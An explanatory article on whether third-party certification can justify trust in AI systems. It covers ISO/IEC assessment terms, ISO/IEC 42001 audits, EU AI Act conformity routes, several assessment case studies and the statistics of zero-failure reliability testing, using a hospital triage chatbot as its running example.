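# Can trust in AI be certified? National verification bodies and the evidence on third-party assessment

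## What certification is and how it relates to trust

Certification is a formal statement that something meets certain requirements, issued by a body that neither made it nor is buying it. Manufacturers have dealt with certification for decades, and governments, companies and nonprofit organisations now offer it, or something close to it, for artificial intelligence (AI). If such a body examines an AI system and reports that it is reliable, what has the body established, and should anyone trust the system more as a result?

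Suppose a hospital wants to buy a triage chatbot, a program that asks patients about their symptoms and advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor this week or stay at home. The hospital did not build the program and cannot easily inspect it. The vendor says it is safe, but a vendor with a bad product would say the same. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), a review of research papers, adds that providers are unlikely to design systems that show users signs of poor quality. So the hospital looks for an outside opinion.

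### Trust and trustworthiness

A system is trustworthy to the extent that it does what its users may reasonably rely on it to do. Trust is people's willingness to rely on the system, so it describes them rather than the system. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) gives the usual, slightly stronger research definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what an automated system does when the outcome is uncertain.

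Some philosophers define trust more narrowly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones, who holds that we can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Jones counts firms and government bodies as agents. On this definition, the hospital can trust the vendor and the assessor, but it can trust the chatbot only if the chatbot is an agent. The dispute matters little for judging certificates, because reliance without trust can also be misplaced.

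Trust and trustworthiness come apart in two directions. *CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a testbed for measuring trust while people use an AI system, writes the difference as a subtraction:

Δ = H − M

H is an estimate of the person's trust, and M is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. The person trusts the system too much if Δ is above some threshold τ, and too little if Δ is below −τ. Between those values, the person's trust is well calibrated. The designer picks τ, and a smaller value suits riskier settings. The formula needs both quantities on one scale, but *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* found that researchers still lack concrete measures for aligning the two in practice.

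People easily come to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, showed 300 people answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and a language model had generated the rest, which physicians sorted into high and low accuracy. The participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's, and they rated even the model's low-accuracy answers about as valid as the doctors'. The participants were rating text with nothing at stake, so the results are only a rough guide to what a worried patient would do.

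People can also mark a system down for reasons unconnected with its quality. In two experiments with 2,280 participants, which *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports, everyone read the same medical advice, but the researchers attributed it to an AI, to a physician or to both together. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label mentioned AI. The words had not changed, so the label alone did the work. (The design cannot tell us which rating was closer to what the advice deserved.)

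A patient who trusts a bad chatbot may stay at home with a heart attack, and a patient who distrusts a good one may ignore a correct instruction to go to hospital. Raising trust is therefore the wrong aim for an assessor. In the 2009 lecture *Trust, Trustworthiness and Audit*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that trust has value to the person who gives it only when it is well placed. O'Neill's examples were the investors who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and the parents who refused a sound measles vaccine. Polls about whom people trust do not help in such cases, because other people's trust may be just as badly placed. Evidence of honesty, competence and reliability does help, but in a complex society most of it has to be indirect. O'Neill presents audit as one way of supplying it.

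*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) reports that, for researchers on automation, trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness also *causes* it. A hospital that buys a chatbot because it liked the sales team does not meet this condition, and is only lucky if the chatbot is good. A certificate could provide the causal link if the chatbot's quality determines whether it gets the certificate and the certificate determines whether the hospital buys it. It cannot do so if every applicant passes or if no buyer understands what the certificate covers.

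### Who assesses, and by what means

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write international technical standards, set out the standard vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC 17000, 2020). Conformity assessment is their general term for demonstrating that something meets stated requirements.

ISO/IEC classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the vendor checks its own chatbot. In a second-party assessment, someone with a user's interest in the chatbot, such as a hospital, checks it. A third-party assessor is independent of the vendor and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control is still doing first-party assessment. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers as second parties because they represent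 users, so a government body that tests AI for the public's sake is not automatically a third party. Independence means freedom from another's control, and the definition does not mention who pays.

Five more terms describe what assessors do. "Object" in the table means whatever is under assessment.

| Term | ISO/IEC meaning, in brief | For the triage chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Determining a characteristic of the object by a set procedure | A laboratory gives the chatbot several hundred written cases and counts how often its advice is not urgent enough |
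| Inspection | Examining the object and judging it against detailed requirements, or against general ones by professional judgement | A physician and an engineer go through the design documents and judge whether the warnings are clear enough for frightened patients |
| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating objectively how far the object fulfils requirements fixed beforehand | An auditor visits the vendor, picks a few patient complaints from the log and traces what staff did about each |
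| Certification | A third party's statement that the object fulfils the requirements | A certification body reviews the findings and issues a certificate for a named version and use |
| Accreditation | A third party's statement that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent at a particular kind of assessment | A national accreditation body examines the certification body |

In ISO/IEC vocabulary, only assessors receive accreditation, but everyday usage is looser, especially in American health care. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that three companies, Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx, received "accreditation" from the health care body URAC for their handling of AI. In ISO/IEC terms, a third party's approval of such a company is certification. A buyer therefore needs to find out which sense of "accreditation" a seller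 means.

### The chain behind a certificate

The chain begins with a written requirement for what a good triage chatbot does. For instance, it might say that in cases which doctors would send to hospital at once, the chatbot recommends something less urgent no more than one time in twenty. The direction of the error matters because, as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out, advice that is too relaxed can deprive a patient of life-saving treatment, while over-cautious advice mainly increases the use of health services. The same paper warns that language models can do well in medical licensing examinations without being safe at triage. A vendor could therefore meet an impressive-sounding requirement that has little to do with the hospital's problem.

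Whoever writes a requirement vouches for a view of what is good enough, not for any particular chatbot. People disagree about who should write requirements. The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), by experts from universities, companies and nonprofit bodies, argues that governments should settle the aims, because standards committees are a poor place to decide what society wants from AI. Without agreed aims, the group adds, assessors "won't know what they are looking for".

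The next step is a test, and its result can only be judged against a requirement. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In the 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough 4 times, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 times and Grok 4.1 11 times. Leaving chance aside, all three would fail if the limit were one in twenty, but ChatGPT-5.5 would pass if it were one in ten.

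A laboratory that reports such counts vouches only for the counts and the procedure behind them, not for how the chatbot handles a child's rash or for the version the vendor releases next month. A hospital also wants its patients to make the right decision, which a test of the chatbot alone does not measure. CancerConnect's *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Medical Advice?* summarises a randomised study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The chatbots on their own identified likely conditions in about 95% of cases, but people who had their help did not always make better decisions.

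The certification body then reviews the evidence, decides whether it shows that the chatbot meets the requirements, and, if it does, issues the certificate. The body vouches for that conclusion within a stated scope, such as one version for adults writing in English. According to ISO/IEC, the statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. ISO/IEC also define surveillance, in which the body repeats its checks to keep the certificate valid, and suspension and withdrawal, which apply if the product no longer qualifies. Without surveillance, a certificate for software that changes often would soon be out of date.

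Accreditation is supposed to give people a reason to believe the certification body. Kuch and Kirmes, writing in *AI Certification* from inside Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, describe the task as checking that assessors work impartially and competently and produce results that others could compare and reproduce. The accreditation body vouches for an assessor only for specified kinds of work, and it does not retest the AI systems the assessor has examined.

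Sources disagree on whether a certificate must come from an accredited body. Kuch and Kirmes write that only accredited bodies may certify, but the definition in ISO/IEC 17000 requires only a third party. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), the former association of national accreditation bodies, also treats accreditation as an option for certification bodies that want to provide further confidence. Accreditation therefore seems to be optional, so the hospital should ask whether the issuer is accredited and whether its accreditation covers AI systems of this kind.

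National accreditation bodies assess one another. In January 2026 Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) announced that it had brought the work of the IAF and its counterpart for laboratories into one organisation. Under its mutual recognition arrangement, countries accept each other's results and certificates. No higher body assesses them. In a lecture that the University of Cambridge reproduces in part, O'Neill sees no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians, and says that "at some point we just have to trust."

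Only the testers and inspectors examine the chatbot itself. Everyone further up the chain provides reasons to trust the people below, but accreditation cannot fix a test that measures the wrong things. For AI, the weaknesses are in the testing and inspection. Kuch and Kirmes argue that the procedures for certifying AI are largely in place, but concede that there are no agreed measures for bias in a dataset, for example, or for when a model counts as "robust". Two competent, accredited assessors could therefore examine the same chatbot, choose different measures and disagree.

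### Certifying the organisation or the product

A hospital may also encounter a certificate that covers how an organisation runs its processes rather than the chatbot itself. This is management-system certification, as distinct from product certification, and it includes who approves changes, how staff handle complaints and whether anyone reviews incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management-system standard for AI.

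ISO 9001, an older standard for quality management, shows how easily buyers can mistake certification of an organisation's management system for certification of its products. IAF and ISO found it necessary to explain that an ISO 9001 certificate does not mean a product is superior or has itself been certified. They expected the certificate to give confidence that the organisation can consistently supply what customers and the law require, which is useful, but they did not promise that every item would conform.

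In the United States, the Joint Commission has launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in health care. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme does not validate or certify individual tools. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey network, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate, after a review of how it manages AI safety, oversight, privacy, transparency and staff training. A patient there can infer that someone has reviewed how the network chooses and monitors its AI, but the certificate does not directly show how often a given chatbot misses an emergency.

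Opinions differ on how much weight organisational certification should carry. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), who advocate certification and wrote *Closing the AI Trust Gap* for the Digital Trust Council, want certificates to rest on real-world outcomes because a record of the steps a company took does not show their results. They give the example of a car, which buyers trust because of how it performs as well as how the factory built it. Kuch and Kirmes are more favourable to management-system certificates, which they call "the only trust anchor available" for complex models whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. They reason that good management can at least control where the model runs and monitor its inputs and outputs.

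That is a good reason to want the controls, but a weaker reason to treat a certificate for them as evidence about the model. "Only" also looks too strong for a task as narrow as triage, where researchers do count the errors. A hospital would want both certificates, but if it could have just one, it would learn more about the chatbot from a relevant product test.

### What the evidence has to answer

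O'Neill proposed two tests for any system of accountability: whether it secures more trustworthy performance, and whether it helps people to place and refuse trust intelligently. O'Neill thought that some existing systems failed one test and some failed both. For AI, it helps to split the first test into whether assessors find faults and whether those faults are fixed, because finding a fault doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it.

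1. Does assessment detect faults? The cleanest evidence would come from systems with known defects, where one can count how many the assessors catch.
2. Does it lead to their repair? A vendor that learns its chatbot misses sepsis may retrain it, or may bury the report and look for a kinder assessor. To tell, one needs error rates before and after assessment, ideally alongside those of similar systems that nobody assessed.
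3. Does it make people's trust more accurate? According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, researchers typically vary how trustworthy a system is and measure whether people's reliance follows. Applied to certificates, this means giving people good and bad chatbots, with and without the assessor's verdict. If the certificate raises reliance on both by the same amount, it has made people more trusting and no better at choosing.

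A yes to one question does not guarantee a yes to the next. A long technical report may give the vendor's engineers exactly what they need but be useless to a patient, while a badge on the screen is easy to read but leaves out nearly everything the assessor learned. O'Neill suspected that this mismatch partly explained why repeated polls showed public trust falling over the same decades in which institutions faced more and more audits. Real malpractice was another possible explanation, and to the extent that it caused the decline, people who trusted less were judging better.

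## How an outside assessor examines an AI system

An assessor of the triage chatbot might study how the vendor runs its business, read the file that European law requires the vendor to keep, work through the vendor's argument that the chatbot is safe, or test the chatbot on cases and count its mistakes. These methods overlap in practice, but one can reveal a fault that another misses.

### Auditing the management system

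ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, written by the certification body LRQA for its customers, describes a two-stage audit.

Stage 1 usually takes two days and is mostly reading and interviews with managers. The auditor reads the AI policy, the risk assessment, the records of internal audits and the statement of applicability, which lists the controls (safeguards such as a sign-off before each release) that the vendor has chosen to adopt. The auditor then checks that these controls fit the risks the vendor has identified. If nobody at the vendor has thought about patients who mistake a heart attack for indigestion, the documents can be consistent and still omit that risk, and the auditor will notice only if they know enough about triage.

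The Stage 1 report lists whatever the organisation has to fix first. Once an independent reviewer has checked that stage, LRQA confirms Stage 2, in which auditors find out whether staff do what the documents describe. They meet senior managers, look at how staff handle incidents and complaints, and test a sample of the controls. At the chatbot vendor, they might pick a recent update and ask who approved it and what tests came first. They would check that the tests took place and that somebody acted on the results, but they would not normally rerun the tests.

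LRQA sorts the problems it finds into two grades. A major nonconformity is a missing or failed part of the management system, or anything that raises significant doubt about whether the organisation can meet its own policy, the law or its customers' requirements. LRQA delays approval until a follow-up audit in these cases. A minor nonconformity is a weakness that has not yet done significant damage. The organisation only has to say what it plans to do about it, so it can receive its certificate before it has fixed the weakness.

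The auditors recommend approval but do not grant it. Reviewers in LRQA's office make an independent check before approval, and TÜV NORD, a German certification body, also separates the decision from the audit. This protects against an auditor who has become too friendly with a client, though the reviewers depend on what the auditor wrote down.

Certificates last three years, with surveillance visits in between. LRQA normally visits every six months and TÜV NORD once a year. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, a surveillance audit takes a third as long as the initial audit. LRQA's auditors use these visits to review complaints, incidents and changes to the system. If they find a major nonconformity, they normally return within three months, and LRQA treats this as the first step towards suspending the certificate.

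LRQA warns clients that its auditors work from samples, so an area where they found no problem may still have one. It keeps its reports confidential unless the client agrees to release them or the accreditation body requires them. A hospital that sees only the certificate therefore doesn't know which minor nonconformities the auditors found, and should ask the vendor for the report.

AI auditors need rules too. When AI audits first went on sale, BSI, Britain's national standards body, which also sells certification, saw a danger of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the new market needed specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff. The final draft also covers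 conflicts of interest and includes a procedure for determining how long an audit should take.

That procedure bases audit time on the number of people involved in the organisation's AI work, then adjusts it up or down for other factors. Headcount is a sensible guide to how much management there is to audit but a poor one to how much harm a system could do, since half a dozen people could run a chatbot that advises a million patients. The value of auditing such a vendor depends heavily on whether the adjustments are large enough.

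Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 came later than the certificates, so an older certificate may predate its issuer's accreditation. BSI (2025) announced in November of that year that it was the first body in the world with accreditation for the standard from UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body. It is also accredited by the Dutch body, RvA.

Even a rigorous audit of this kind can establish only that the vendor measures the chatbot's error rate and has a procedure for handling a bad result. The audit does not produce an error rate itself.

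### Assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to individual AI systems as well as to the companies that supply them. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) lists the Act's requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which cover risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider, roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must show that the system meets these requirements.

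"High-risk" does not mean that an outsider will examine the system. Article 43 of the Act sets out who does the assessment:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition and emotion recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
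| Other listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or scoring people's credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore checks its own compliance. A triage chatbot sold as a medical device would probably follow the rules in the last row, so whether an outside assessor examines it depends on medical device law.

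The duties for the listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them a few days before that deadline (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Anyone studying whether the Act's assessments improve AI systems will therefore have no compulsory assessments to examine for at least another year.

In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration that the system conforms. The documentation must describe, among other things, how the provider built and tested the system and what data it used. Where a notified body takes part, it reviews the same material. Kuch and Kirmes divide this review into an audit of the quality management system and an inspection of the technical documentation, in which the body checks that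 the documents cover all of the Act's requirements. Where the Act requires a notified body, the provider may not put the CE mark on the system without a positive decision from that body. The body's identification number then follows the CE mark, so a buyer can tell which kind of assessment the system went through.

The procedure in Annex VII of the Act begins with the provider's own account of the system, which an assessor can review without testing the system itself. The notified body can ask for more evidence or tests, and must carry out suitable tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can even get access to the trained model when other means have failed. These are strong formal powers, but a busy assessor who finds the provider's account convincing may never use them.

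Whatever route the provider takes, somebody has to decide what "accurate" or "robust" means for the system. The EU uses harmonised standards for this, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume the system meets the matching requirements of the Act unless someone shows otherwise. Autischer and colleagues explain that this presumption starts only when the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to the standard, and that work on the standards has fallen well behind schedule.

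A buyer could easily misread the status of EN 18286, the standard for quality management. On 23 July 2026, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition and described it as "providing presumption of conformity". Two days earlier, slides for a BSI webinar (2026) had listed the standard as neither published nor cited in the Official Journal. Publication does not establish that the standard has been cited, so a provider should check for the citation before relying on it. Even with the citation, EN 18286 addresses only Article 17, the Act's requirement for a quality management system.

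The slides also show why an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is no substitute. Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the Act, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent requirement. Article 17 also requires procedures for managing data, whereas an organisation can leave out the matching controls in ISO/IEC 42001. Finally, Article 17 requires design checks on each AI system, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets its requirements at process level.

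A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has applied harmonised standards or official specifications in full. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. The shortage of standards therefore means that providers need an outside assessor when the assessor has the least to measure against and must work from the general wording of the Act. This is defensible, since a vague rule needs an impartial judge more than a precise one does, but it also makes assessors more likely to disagree.

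An assessor becomes a notified body only when an EU member state designates it. BSI and the German testing company Dekra have both obtained accreditation, which supports an application for designation but does not replace it. A provider should therefore check that its chosen assessor has both. BSI announced its accreditation for high-risk biometric systems in March 2026, and Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* covers Dekra's plans for the same market. BSI says in *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* that its assessors will evaluate technical documentation, quality management systems and supporting evidence, following the Act's procedure.

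### Arguing from evidence about one system

An assessor can also begin with a claim about a single system, such as "this chatbot is reliable enough for adults with chest pain", and ask what would justify it. The provider supplies evidence and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. The assessor looks for missing evidence and gaps in the argument.

The AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, is a long questionnaire covering six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor first works out how much harm a failure in each dimension could do in the application. For the dimensions that matter, the assessor then collects test results, design documents and operating records, and explains how they show that the system meets each criterion.

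Autischer and colleagues used the catalogue to assess a real system, which failed at first and later passed. The system is part of RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam watches a viewer's face while a film plays, and the film changes with the viewer's apparent emotion. The researchers had rebuilt the system themselves, so this was a first-party assessment, but it is useful here because they published so much detail.

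The researchers' earlier attempt had ended in a list of faults that could not be fixed, because nobody maintained the original software any more. For the new study they rebuilt the model to match the original's documented behaviour and began again. The rebuilt model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise, and was right on 53.88% of its validation images, against 25% for random guessing among four equally common emotions. The training images came with no information about age, gender or race, so the researchers could not check for fairness. When they estimated these characteristics with another program, they found that white faces dominated the data.

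Technical testing also turned up a problem that the accuracy figure had hidden. The model gave each of its answers a confidence of only about 27%, barely above an even split between the four emotions. The researchers measured this indecision with entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to emotion i. If the model gives one emotion a probability of 1, H is 0. If it gives all four a probability of 0.25, H reaches its maximum of ln 4, or about 1.386. The rebuilt model scored 1.38, so it gave the four emotions almost equal probabilities for every face.

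The researchers then built a better model. They added a third set of images, labelled the images by age, gender and race, and simulated bad lighting and head coverings. The new model has over 300,000 adjustable parameters, where the old one had about 1,700. They assessed it again for reliability and fairness, and concluded that it met the catalogue's requirements for both:

| Measure | First model | New model |
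|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% (minimum: 60%) |
| Confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | not measured | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Accuracy for faces aged 70 and over | not measured | 45.61% |

This is decent evidence that a structured assessment can lead to repairs. The questions about fairness prompted the researchers to look for data they lacked, and the model improved. The size of the improvement is less clear because the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images.

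The confidence figures deserve more suspicion than the researchers give them. Confidence is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. The first model was underconfident, as it was right about twice as often as its confidence suggested. The new model's average confidence is 78.7%, but it is right 68.19% of the time, so it is overconfident by about ten percentage points. Some of the rise in confidence probably has little to do with recognising faces. The first model's training rewarded the overall pattern of its four outputs and ignored their size, while the new training directly rewards a high probability for the correct answer. An outside assessor with some knowledge of machine learning might well have objected to counting the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability.

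An outsider might also have objected to the fairness verdict. The researchers call the demographic gaps acceptable "across all tested categories", yet accuracy for people aged 70 and over is more than 20 points below that for younger people. They say that they could not find more images of older faces, that older people are not the installation's main audience, and that other uses would require a fix before certification. That is reasonable for an art installation, but the pass then depends on who uses the system, and a buyer who saw only the word "fairness" on a certificate would not know this.

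The assessment also left out four of the six dimensions. The researchers omitted some of these for lack of time, although they carried the same medium level of risk as reliability and fairness. A complete assessment would not have satisfied the AI Act either, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard. Once the Act's duties apply, a commercial provider of an emotion recognition system could not rely on self-assessment until suitable standards or specifications exist, because emotion recognition is one of the Act's biometric uses.

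### An early trial with outside assessors

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University designed a framework for outside assessors in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They use "assurance" to mean an assessment that covers both how people built a system and how well it turned out, and that aims to improve the system as well as judge it. Their funders included the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the accounting firm PwC, through a centre it sponsors at the university.

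The assessor first identifies the people responsible for the system, from the leaders who commissioned it to the users and the people it affects. A matrix shows who should answer for each stage of the work, and an interview script supplies the questions. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, then grades each part of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for process and outcome. On organisational fit, for example, a team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how people do the task at present. It gets the lowest outcome grade if the existing way of working beats the AI system in every relevant respect. Finally, the assessor gives the whole system one of four ratings, the lowest of which is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation".

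The team tried the framework on two systems, each at a different organisation. A large private firm had built a tool for tagging business documents but had abandoned it before the assessment. A public agency was testing a tool to help allocate housing assistance. The researchers interviewed four people about the first tool and seven about the second. They also gave six experts in AI auditing and governance a ten-minute presentation of the framework and then asked for their opinions. They found these experts largely through professional contacts.

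The interviews revealed serious faults that an accuracy test would have missed. Staff at the private firm described pressure from above to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. The intended users had too little say, and one designer spoke of "building something that no one was asking for." At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool affected people further down the line but had no way to find out.

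The trial is weak evidence that outside assessment works. Kim and colleagues call it exploratory and say that a proper test would be a randomised study that follows systems over time. The trial covered only two organisations, so we can't tell how the framework would do elsewhere. The researchers also revised their questions and grading after the first case, so the revised framework was tested only once, by the people who had designed it. The staff interviewed about the abandoned tool already knew that the project had failed, and hindsight makes causes easier to name. Nobody had an independent list of either system's faults, so the researchers could not count the ones that the interviews missed.

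The larger gap is that the researchers collected no data, performance figures or documentation from either organisation. They tested only the half of the framework that relies on interviews, not the half that examines the system. On the framework's own scale, an assessor with so little access would arguably have to report it as inadequate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and say that outsiders often struggle to get such material unless the law requires its release.

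One expert, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Other experts worried that assessors would apply the grades inconsistently, and one thought the framework suited general-purpose AI less well. A housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions at all, although the method is meant to include the people a system affects.

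### Testing the system itself

The most direct way to find out how an AI system behaves is to run it. The assessor agrees on the measures with the client, chooses or builds a set of test cases, runs the system on them and compares the results with a target.

BSI has sold a service of this kind for some time. According to its *AI Performance Assessment*, BSI checks whether the data are sound and representative, how accurate the model is, whether it treats groups of people differently, and how well it copes with change. The client receives a "Confirmation Letter" as evidence that BSI has tested the model against set measures (*AI Performance*, 2025). BSI also offers the service for software updates, according to the same brochure.

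A buyer who sees such a letter needs to ask what the target was. Biometric Update's *Corsight first to complete BSI's AI facial recognition trustworthiness evaluation* describes a BSI test of Corsight AI's face recognition software. The test was based on ISO standards and was meant to check whether the product performs as its provider claims. This helps buyers, since vendors exaggerate. However, a triage chatbot could pass a test of its vendor's claim that it catches 80% of emergencies, and the hospital might still be right to refuse it because it misses one in five.

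*BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, October 2026) reports three new offerings from BSI. Only the offering for large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) is mainly a test. BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes technical testing, against defined and measurable criteria, of a model that a client has adapted for its own purposes. Such a test is closer to what the hospital needs than a score for the underlying model, because the vendor's instructions and additional data can change how the model answers.

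The biometric scheme is the assessment of documents and management under the AI Act. BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment* describes the third scheme, which examines how well a provider identifies and controls the risks of one product, using guidance from NIST and the standard ISO/IEC 23894. It is meant for products that the law does not require an outsider to assess. Because it covers a single product, it is more specific than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it still examines how people manage the product's risks.

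BSI also certifies AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, such as issuing refunds or booking appointments. The scheme comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), whose standard for agents is AIUC-1. According to BSI's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the certification combines an audit with tests of safety, security, reliability and operational controls. This combination suits agents because tests can show whether an agent issues refunds it should refuse, while an audit can show whether the company would notice such errors.

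The frequency of testing matters because each result covers only one version of the product. If a vendor releases a faulty update at a random time between scheduled tests, the assessor's first chance to catch it will come an average of about six weeks later if tests are quarterly, or six months later if they are yearly. Even frequent scheduled tests leave patients exposed for a while, so it would be better to test each significant update before its release and keep scheduled tests to cover changes the vendor didn't think were significant.

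Practice on retesting is unsettled. BSI's public description of its LLM service gives no interval for it. General guidance on designing assessment schemes is also still in draft. DIN, the German standards institute, invited comments until 3 November 2026 on *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), a draft international framework for assessing AI systems. Until there is an agreed rule, a hospital that wants the chatbot retested after every update will have to write that into its contract with the vendor.

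## How much reliability testing can establish

An assessor who tests the triage chatbot on ten written emergencies and sees no mistakes has learned very little. A chatbot that gets one emergency in four wrong would still get all ten right about once in every eighteen attempts. A longer run of correct answers is better evidence, and the assessor can calculate how long it needs to be with simple arithmetic.

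### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the chatbot gives dangerously relaxed advice in a proportion p of emergencies. It handles any one case correctly with probability 1 − p, so it handles n independent cases correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the assessor needs enough cases that a chatbot with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect score:

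(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The assessor then takes logarithms and divides by ln(1 − p). This is a negative number, so the inequality turns round:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To rule out a rate of one failure in 1,000, the assessor divides −2.9957 by −0.0010005 to get 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 cases without a failure. For a small failure rate p, the number of cases needed is close to 3/p, so a limit a thousand times stricter takes about a thousand times as many cases.

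Under this rule a single mistake sinks the claim. An assessor can plan to tolerate one mistake, in which case the chance of no failures and the chance of exactly one must add up to 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For a rate of one in 1,000, this takes 4,742 cases.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, no failures allowed | Cases needed, one failure allowed | Physician time to grade the no-failure test, at five minutes a case |
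|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | 250,000 hours, or about 140 working years |

The longer test is often worth the money, because the zero-failure rule can reject good products. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 emergencies has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in 1,000, yet it would fail the 2,995-case test about 26% of the time, compared with about 8% for the 4,742-case test. The assessor has to choose the test beforehand. If an assessor plans on 2,995 cases, sees one failure and then continues to 4,742, a chatbot exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it can pass with either no failures in the first 2,995 cases or only one in all 4,742.

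Published tests of chatbots can be much smaller than this. ChatGPT-5.5 made 4 errors in 50 high-risk breathing cases, a rate of 8%, but that result does not establish that its true failure rate is below one in ten. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 17% would do at least that well more than 5% of the time. Even a perfect score would not have established a limit of one in twenty, which requires 59 cases without an error.

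"95% confidence" means that a chatbot at the limit or worse would pass at most one time in twenty. It is easy to misread as a 95% chance that a chatbot which has passed is good, but that chance also depends on which chatbots are tested. Suppose 1,000 chatbots take the 2,995-case test, and 900 of them fail once in 1,000 emergencies while the other 100 fail once in 10,000. About 45 of the worse ones and 74 of the better ones would pass, so 38% of the certificates would go to chatbots that should not have passed.

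### When the requirement is very strict

Some safety-critical systems must be far more reliable than a triage chatbot. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of civil airliners, for which the usual requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Meeting that requirement still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

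Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer could conclude if software had run for t₀ hours without failing. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the software, they derived a simple formula:

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. The same rule holds for any length of time, so even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require first observing a billion, which would take about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would cut this to 114 years.

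The formula carries over to cases. After 2,995 clean emergencies, the chance that the next 30,000 will also be clean is about 9%.

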